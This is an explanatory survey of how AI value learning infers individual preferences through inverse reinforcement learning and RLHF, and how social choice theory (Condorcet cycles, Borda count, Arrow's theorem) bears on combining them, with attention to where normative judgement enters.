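# Combining the inferred preferences of individuals into the values of groups and of humanity, and where normative judgement enters

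## From one person's behaviour to the values of a group: the basic ideas

Preference aggregation for artificial intelligence is the attempt to find out what many people value and combine the findings into one set of values that a machine can act on. It draws on machine learning methods that estimate what a person wants from their behaviour or answers, and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. The group may be the passengers in one car, the users of one chatbot or all of humanity. Where members' preferences conflict, alignment (the effort to make AI systems respect human preferences) becomes a problem of social choice, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) puts it.

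The process has three stages. Designers first choose whose data to collect. They then use the data to estimate a reward function for each person, which models what the person wants by giving states or actions a numerical score. Finally, they combine the reward functions into values for the group. For a self-driving car, this would mean deciding whose driving or opinions to record, estimating how much each person cares about speed, safety and fuel, and choosing one driving style for the car. Real systems often merge these stages, as the usual way of training chatbots does.

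### A model of choices over time

A researcher who wants to estimate what a driver cares about first needs a mathematical description of driving. The usual one is a Markov decision process. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, it has five parts:

- a set of states, such as the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it;
- a set of actions, such as turning, braking or overtaking;
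- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action;
- a reward function r(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for 8.1 now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards. If the main road is jammed, turning into a slow side street may have a low immediate reward but a high value.

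Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for the policy that earns the most reward. This works for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but few tasks have rewards that are so easy to specify. Nobody knows how to write down the reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function they are pursuing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to the older idea of revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose.

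### From behaviour to a reward function

To reason backwards from actions to wants, IRL needs a planner, meaning a model of how a person turns wants into actions. A planner that always picks the best action is too strict, because real drivers miss exits and take different routes on different days. The common choice is noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely and no action is certain:

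P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of an action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the available actions. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows towards infinity the choices approach perfect rationality, as *Human irrationality* (2021) explains. Suppose the motorway has value 3 for a driver and the back road has value 2. She takes the motorway half the time with β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time with β = 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time with β = 5.

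Inference reverses this calculation. In the version of IRL that Rawat and Rust describe in most detail, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel and litres of fuel. The algorithm starts with guessed weights, computes how a noisily rational driver with those weights would behave, and compares the predicted trips with the recorded ones. If the predicted trips take longer, it puts more weight on saving time. It repeats these steps until the predicted totals for time and fuel match the recorded ones.

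The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that in 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in trips they had not used to fit the model. A team working with Google Maps data later fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But predicting and recommending routes well requires less than knowing what drivers value. Skalse and Abate note that whether the inferred reward matches a person's true intentions matters a great deal for learning their preferences, but need not matter for imitating their behaviour. Several reward functions also usually fit the same behaviour.

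Choices alone don't determine β, because they depend only on the product of β and the value gap between the options. A driver who takes the motorway 73 per cent of the time might have a value gap of 1 and a β of 1, or a gap of 0.2 and a β of 5. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods, which compute a probability for each candidate reward function, leave the designer to choose β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful. This is because a designer who assumes people are more rational than they are will mistake their errors for preferences.

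There is also some disagreement about what the noise represents. Economists use nearly the same formula in dynamic discrete choice, where, Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses the best option, for reasons the observer only partly sees. An early Bayesian form of IRL, from 2007, treats the same randomness as error. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula from a person who settles for "good enough", with β falling as the person tolerates a larger shortfall from the best. The formula therefore fits a driver who takes the scenic road one day in four whether she is making a mistake, enjoying the view or not bothering to optimise. A machine driving on her behalf would need to distinguish between these cases, because it should presumably correct her mistakes but still take the scenic road if she enjoys it.

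### From comparisons to a reward function

Watching people act is slow, and for some products, such as the answers of a chatbot, there is little natural behaviour to watch. Researchers therefore often show people two options and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model links the answers to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option an even chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. The 73 per cent figure matches the motorway example because the Bradley-Terry model can be treated as noisy rationality for a choice between two options, with β set to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does.

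Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers have a pretrained language model write several responses to each prompt, and human annotators compare the responses in pairs and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. During this step, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores new responses that no human has compared.

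RLHF fits one reward function to all the annotators' answers together, without fitting one for each annotator. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B once each, and 60 choose A. The fitted reward for A exceeds the reward for B by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. The result is the same whether every annotator leans slightly towards A or 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a common truth. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that many of these disagreements are valid differences of view that call for mediation, and that RLHF rarely uses the methods social choice theory has developed for this purpose.

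### Combining the results

What a combining rule can do depends on how much information the individual scores contain. A utility is a number that represents how highly a person ranks an option. Ordinal utility records only the order. If a passenger prefers a fast ride to a moderate one and a moderate one to a slow one, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 2, 1 represent her preferences equally well. Cardinal utility also records the size of the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the usual way to measure those gaps, which uses gambles. Suppose the fast ride has a utility of 1 and the slow ride 0. If the passenger is indifferent between a moderate ride for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the fast ride and a 20 per cent chance of the slow one, her utility for the moderate ride is 0.8. Another passenger with the same ranking might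 have a utility of 0.2 for the moderate ride.

The zero and the unit on such a scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. This causes no problem within one person's scale, but it matters when we add two people's utilities, because addition requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's.

A social welfare function is a rule that takes each group member's ranking of the options, or utility for each option, and produces a single ranking for the group. Majority voting on pairs of options is a simple candidate that needs only ordinal input. Adding up utilities is another, but it needs cardinal input on a common scale. The two can disagree. Suppose two passengers each gain 2 units from a fast ride and a resident of the street loses 10. The majority favours the fast ride, but the sum is −6, which favours the slow one. Dividing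 the resident's scale by ten changes none of her choices between gambles, yet it raises the sum to +3, so the fast ride wins. Bradley-Terry scores have the same problem, because the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose, and a mild preference can be as consistent as a passionate one. Voting on rankings avoids comparing scales, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions all at once.

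### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A social welfare function starts from a list of people and their preferences, which somebody has to draw up first. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three decisions that any process of this kind requires and illustrates them with self-driving cars.

Standing concerns whose preferences count. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them. They may like to arrive early, even if this causes extra pollution that affects people outside the car. Baum cites a study in which a self-driving car's energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming, which would add up to a great deal across a worldwide fleet.

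Measurement is how designers identify the preferences of each person whose views count. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving record would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire about how she thinks she should drive would save energy. Both methods are technically simple, and Baum grants that each has some claim to capture her "true" view.

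Aggregation is the rule that combines the measured preferences. One person may hold that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute excessively, and another that nobody should ever lose the right to drive as they like. If each refuses any trade-off, both views are in effect infinitely strong in opposite directions, and their sum is undefined. A designer can get an answer by capping the strength of everyone's views, but this misrepresents both people.

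### Values about values

The fast-driving environmentalist may have an opinion on which of her two measurements to use. Such opinions are common. If a smoker lights a cigarette every two hours, a reward function inferred from that behaviour would give smoking a high score. He may agree that he craves cigarettes but not want the craving counted when someone works out what is good for him. This second attitude is a meta-value (some authors say meta-preference), a value about values. Meta-values can also concern other people, as when a voter holds that children should have a say, or circumstances, as when a patient asks her doctors to follow the instructions she wrote while well and ignore what she says in a delirium. Many philosophers would go further, towards idealisation, which replaces what a person now wants with what the person would want under better conditions, such as full information,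 a calm mood and no errors of reasoning.

All of this concerns what people value, which is a separate matter from what a machine should do about it. "Most residents of this city want self-driving cars to keep below 30 kilometres an hour" is a descriptive claim, and a good survey could show it to be false. "Self-driving cars in this city ought to keep below 30, because most residents want it" is a normative claim. It rests on both the survey result and the premise that the wishes of most residents should govern the cars, which no survey can establish. Baum calls the general form of that premise social choice ethics, the view that an AI's ethical framework should match society's aggregate views.

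IRL by itself is descriptive. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), the host Lucas Perry described it as an empirical route to "descriptive ethics", an account of what a given agent values at a given time. His guest Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a researcher on value learning, accepted that description but preferred to describe IRL as a way of modelling behaviour with a built-in assumption that the person is pursuing a goal. On his account, even the description depends on an assumption the researcher makes. The result is also seldom used only as a description. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture", in which the task is to understand the world, with a "control culture", in which the task is to act in it. When a researcher infers a reward function from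 drivers and then installs it in a car, the work moves from inference to control.

A normative judgement enters, at the latest, when someone uses the group's values to direct a machine. It may enter much earlier, when someone chooses the evidence for those values. Car owners' driving records could suggest that a city wants one thing, while a questionnaire sent to every resident could suggest another. The central question is whether people's own meta-values, meaning their views about who should count and which of their own habits and moods to trust, can settle this choice, or whether someone must always judge what ought to count. One response is that the choice is a further matter of fact. A researcher can find out people's meta-values and follow them, so careful description is enough. The opposing response is that finding them out already requires deciding whom to ask, how and when, and Baum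 argues that designers cannot delegate such decisions to the process itself.

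## Mathematical results on inferring one person's values

Even unlimited data on a person's behaviour doesn't determine their reward function, because many reward functions fit the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give three reasons for this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Two come from earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. The third, which they add, is that the person's rationality is unknown, and more observation may not resolve this.

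### Scale, environment and rationality

Part of the ambiguity arises because the zero and unit of any utility scale are arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as unproblematic for inferring one person's values, because changing the zero or the unit does not change the order of her preferences.

A less obvious change, called potential shaping, also leaves behaviour the same. It gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 5 at a petrol station and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting (γ = 1). The driver gains 5 when she arrives at the station and loses 5 when she leaves, so the total for a trip that passes through it is unchanged. But the rewards for individual steps seem to show that she loves arriving at petrol stations and hates leaving them.

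*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, under noisy rationality, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that fits any policy giving every action some chance. A driver who takes the motorway 73 per cent of the time and the back road 27 per cent gets −0.31 for the motorway and −1.31 for the back road, and these rewards reproduce those frequencies exactly. Economists usually pick one reward function from the many that fit by adding a convention, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. The same paper proves that the convention is unnecessary for comparing two policies in a fixed environment. It matters when the environment or the discount factor changes.

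Observing a person in too few environments is another problem. A commuter who crosses the same bridge every day may like the view or may just want to arrive early, and an observer could find out which by watching her on a day when the bridge is slow. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that, if the transition rules of the observed environments differ enough, the inferred reward function will carry over to new environments even when it isn't fully identified. Observing a single environment doesn't guarantee this. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard planners guarantees that the inferred reward will still pick out the right policies if the transition rule or discount factor changes.

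A similar limit applies to predicting AI agents, even ones that are competent and choose optimally. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Two different models of the world fit everything an observer has seen. If the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other. The observer in this example knows what the AI is trying to achieve and lacks only knowledge of its beliefs.

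Inferring someone's values is harder when the observer doesn't know how competently she pursues her goals. Watching her in more situations may not help, because the same unknown biases may affect her choices in all of them.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π. A reward function R can take any values between −1 and 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if p(R) = π, and the observer must find the compatible pair that describes the person.

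According to the theorem, for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. A driver who always takes the motorway could therefore have any reward function, including one under which the motorway is the worst option.

Three pairs are especially easy to build from the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate because they fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it.

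| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always does it |

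Choosing the wrong pair can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the reward the best policy would have earned. Suppose a machine must choose between two roads for the driver, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, from taking a road worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine that always takes the motorway risks the full 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy has a lower worst case, because any other split favours one road and that road may be the bad one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Since every reward function is compatible with the driver's behaviour, watching her does not lower this bound.

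### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they commonly prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would make it possible to infer a person's values. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

They argue that a preference for simplicity cannot rule out the degenerate pairs, because these are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program that outputs any compatible pair needs only a few more lines to output the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to build any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them is much more complex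 than the policy.

It also cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p would produce for its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The pair (−p, −R) needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as (p, R).

Whether the difference is only "a few more lines" depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, which can express these operations briefly. They also argue that the problem remains when a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

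They also conjecture that the pair most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the wrong answer, and even if it is false, the razor is not enough to determine whether a person loves or hates what she does.

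### A reward and its negative in a game of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example than the reversed pair, which may look like an algebraic trick because hardly anyone consistently pursues the opposite of what they want. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently.

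Suppose Alice wins or loses 1 unit if she calls, and gets 0 if she folds. If she wants money, she might go by the cards and put her chance of winning at 95 per cent, which makes calling worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to her. But perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, so her reward function is the exact negative. She might then go by his confidence and put her chance of winning at 10 per cent, which makes calling worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. She calls in both cases, and does so sensibly given her beliefs, even though the two reward functions are opposites.

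An observer would normally wait for a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way already assumes a great deal about how people think. The theorem assumes that the observer knows how Alice behaves in every situation, and the reversed pair fits all of that behaviour.

### Whether the missing assumption is normative

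Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume argued that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought". They say that the assumptions connecting the two are normative and cannot be deduced from observations alone.

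The theorem resembles Hume's gap less than it seems to. Whether Alice wants money or wants Bob to win is a question about her psychology. The theorem shows that two hypotheses fit everything she would ever do, which is a problem of underdetermination. Such problems are common in science, and other kinds of evidence can sometimes solve them. Hume's gap would remain even if we had a complete account of Alice's mind, because that account would not settle whether anyone, including a machine, should help her get what she wants.

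Armstrong and Mindermann describe evidence that could settle the question about Alice. They write two short programs that she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. The programs can produce the same action, but anyone who reads the code can see whether Alice wants money. They add that this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a brain has no labelled variables. Neuroscientists would need assumptions about how brains work to interpret what they found, but further experiments could support or undermine those assumptions.

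There is still a good case for the word "normative". On Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, the missing assumptions cover which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and people disagree about the second. In the Allais paradox, many people choose between gambles in a way that breaks a standard axiom of decision theory. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who has to classify these choices as preferences or mistakes must take a side in that dispute.

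The smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes raises the same difficulty. Suppose a brain scan found one process that produces his craving and another that produces his wish to quit. The scan might identify his reward function if that term just means whatever quantity a certain circuit maximises. But if it means what a machine should promote on his behalf, someone must still decide whether the craving belongs in it or counts as a fault in the planner. So the assumption the theorem leaves open becomes normative only when the inferred reward function is supposed to separate what matters to a person from their mistakes, which is usually why a designer wants it.

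People work out what others want all the time and often agree, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Researchers could study these assumptions and build them into a machine, and the study would be purely descriptive. But the assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A designer would therefore have to choose whose assumptions to copy. Armstrong's later work tries to base this choice on people's own meta-preferences.

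### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Another way to supply the missing information is to collect behaviour on tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a neural network on many such tasks in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). Each task comes with recordings of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards, and the network learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour without an explicit planner. A reversed reward function would contradict the labels, so the training data rule it out.

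The method was tested on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a policy trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

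Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour, so a demonstrator can be irrational as long as the irrationality follows the same pattern in both.

The rewards in these experiments came from a simulator. To do something similar with people, a researcher could pay volunteers to reach an airport as fast as possible, learn what kinds of mistakes they make, and use this to interpret the trips they choose for themselves. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes with their own goals as with assigned ones, an ordinary hypothesis about psychology that researchers can test on more assigned tasks. Testing it on a person's deepest values would be much harder, because the researcher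 would already need to know those values.

### What happens when the planner is wrong

In practice, most designers assume a planner, and the assumption is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. In their model, the algorithm looks for a reward function that would make the assumed planner produce the observed behaviour. The inferred reward function meets their weaker standard if it has the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

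If the designer assumes that people always act optimally, no error in the planner is harmless by either standard. Assuming noisy rationality instead recovers the right best policies as long as the person's best actions are also her most frequent ones. The model will still identify the better road if the driver takes the worse one 5 per cent of the time or 45 per cent, in any pattern. It fails for the smoker who usually lights up when, by his own true reward function, he would do better not to. To recover the full ranking, the noisy-rationality model must be correct in everything except the value of β.

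Under any of the standard planners, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to wrong conclusions about a person's values. Suppose a woman discounts tomorrow's rewards by 30 per cent. She chooses a meal worth 10 to her today over one worth 12 tomorrow, because the later meal is worth only 8.4 to her now. A designer who assumes that she doesn't discount will conclude that the second meal is worth less than 10, and a machine that relied on this conclusion would give her the wrong meal if both were available today. Skalse and Abate find the result surprising, since researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They note, however, that their criteria require an exact match, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis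 to small changes in the observed policy and to errors in the planner's parameters.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how large the error in the inferred reward can get. For tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle, they prove that the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the assumed planner is to the real one. Their proof constructs such a case by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

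Their optimistic theorem adds a condition, called log-concavity, on how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, an action that has lost favour as a reward parameter increases must not regain it as the parameter increases further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the planner

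The planner's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the planner's error halves the upper limit on the reward's error, so a more accurate psychological model gives a tighter limit. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

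They also tested the idea on data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect piloting gave wrong estimates of where the players were trying to land, and its estimates improved steadily as the assumed planner came closer to how the players actually flew. Small errors in the planner never caused large errors in the estimate. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and the theory assumes that a correct planner would identify the reward uniquely, so it sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

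Knowing roughly how someone errs may be enough to improve inferences about their values. In simulations that included a self-driving car, *Human irrationality* found that assuming noisy rationality often led to very poor estimates. Assuming the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often gave much better ones, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

The same problem arises when people compare a chatbot's answers. Some methods lower β for all feedback in a scenario where bias is likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discounts feedback from people who avoided the bias, and argues for adjusting β separately for each piece of feedback. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises the common assumption that people's errors are temporary and disappear with more data. A user with confirmation bias gives more weight to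 evidence that supports what they already believe, so further feedback from that user may contain the same distortion.

### Acting when several reward functions remain

A machine may have to act before anyone has resolved the ambiguity. Most existing methods arbitrarily pick one reward function from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence, and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead choose the action whose worst loss across the whole set is smallest.

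Suppose two reward functions fit a driver's record. One gives the motorway 10 and the back road 0, and the other gives the reverse. Both give a mixed route 7. A machine that follows either function could lose 10 if the other is correct, while the mixed route loses at most 3. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss of 3 the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. If it is too large, the designer needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee.

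The method still needs an assumption about the planner to define the feasible set, such as that the driver's choices are within a certain distance of the best. Without one, the set contains every reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann's half-maximal regret bound applies again.

These bounds cover every reward function that fits the behaviour, however strange, and don't measure how probable each one is. People could therefore still be right nearly every time they assume that someone who keeps ordering chocolate likes it. An error rate would have to come from experiments, but in experiments like Lunar Lander, the researchers could check the inferred goal only because they had chosen the true goal themselves. When people choose their own goals, the usual check is to ask them, but their answers are also behaviour that someone has to interpret.

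## Mathematical results on combining known preferences

Even if researchers learned exactly what each person prefers, they could not determine the group's values from those preferences alone, because different ways of combining them can give different answers.

### One street, several answers

A council must decide what to do with a street. Option A leaves it open to cars, option B narrows the road to widen the pavements, and option C closes it to cars. Of the 100 residents, 60 have a utility of 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The other 40 have a utility of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C.

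A beats both other options by 60 votes to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. The Borda count gives each resident's first choice 2 points, the second choice 1 and the last choice 0, and adds up the points. The council could also add up the utilities, or choose the option that is best for whoever would be worst off.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
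|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Beats B and C, 60 to 40 | Beats only C | Loses to both | A |
| Borda count | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| Sum of utilities | 60 | 52 | 20 | A |
| Utility of the worst-off resident | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | B |

These results differ because each rule uses different information. Majority voting does not use the fact that B is nobody's last choice. The Borda count does, but it does not measure how little the 60 care for B. The sum reflects that, but under it the gains of the 60 can outweigh the losses of the 40, which cannot happen under the worst-off rule.

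The answer also depends on the arbitrary units of people's utilities. Doubling the minority's numbers would make the totals 60 for A, 92 for B and 40 for C, and B would win.

The result also depends on who has standing, meaning whose preferences count. If the council also consulted 25 children who share the minority's ranking, B would beat A by 65 votes to 60. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so leaving out children can exclude a group this large.

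### Condorcet cycles

Majority voting gives a clear answer on this street, but it doesn't always. Suppose 35 residents rank the options A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 32 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Whichever option the council picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

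According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, such cycles are probable in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from this assumption can make them much rarer. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if the options lie along a single dimension and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The street's options can be ordered by how much room they leave for cars, and the original 100 residents fit Black's pattern. The 32 residents in the second example don't, because they would most like to ban cars but would rather leave the street as it is than narrow it.

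### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such problems. He set out conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
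- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever everyone else prefers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, shows that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence. If the 40 residents who like B best came to prefer A to C, A would now beat B by 160 points to 140, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

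The proof concerns which groups can force a result. A group is decisive for A over B if the rule ranks A above B whenever all the group's members do and everyone else disagrees. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive for every pair of options. The rest of the proof has two steps.

1. *A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for all.* Suppose a group is decisive for A over B. Its members rank the options A, B, C, and everyone else puts B above both A and C. The rule ranks A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees. It must therefore rank A above C. The outsiders may rank A and C either way, and independence means that views about B cannot affect this result. So the group can force A above C whatever anyone else thinks. Similar arguments cover every other pair.

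2. *Any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.* Split the group into two parts, North and South. North ranks the options A, B, C, South ranks them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, A, B, as in Condorcet's cycle. All of North and South prefer B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If it also ranks B above A, then South is decisive, because only South prefers B to A. If it doesn't, A is at least level with B and therefore above C. Only North prefers A to C, so North is decisive.

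Repeating the second step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

### Ways around the theorem

Giving up one of the conditions avoids the impossibility, but some of the rules this allows are unattractive. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, every rule that meets the other conditions creates an oligarchy, a set of people who each hold a veto. Dropping the Pareto condition allows a rule that produces the same ranking whatever people prefer, or one that always reverses one person's preferences.

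Giving up independence is more promising, and most familiar voting methods do so. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that the condition treats relevant information as irrelevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A defender of the Borda count could similarly argue that the 40 residents show that A is their last choice by ranking even a complete ban on cars above it, and that the council may reasonably take this into account.

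Another argument for keeping independence is that rules without it are easy to manipulate. If the 60 residents who like A best pretend that B is their last choice, the Borda scores become 120 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C, so A wins. Other rules can be manipulated too. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner, and can pick any of at least three options, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. This matters when people supply the data and know how the council will use them, but it wouldn't if the council already knew everyone's preferences.

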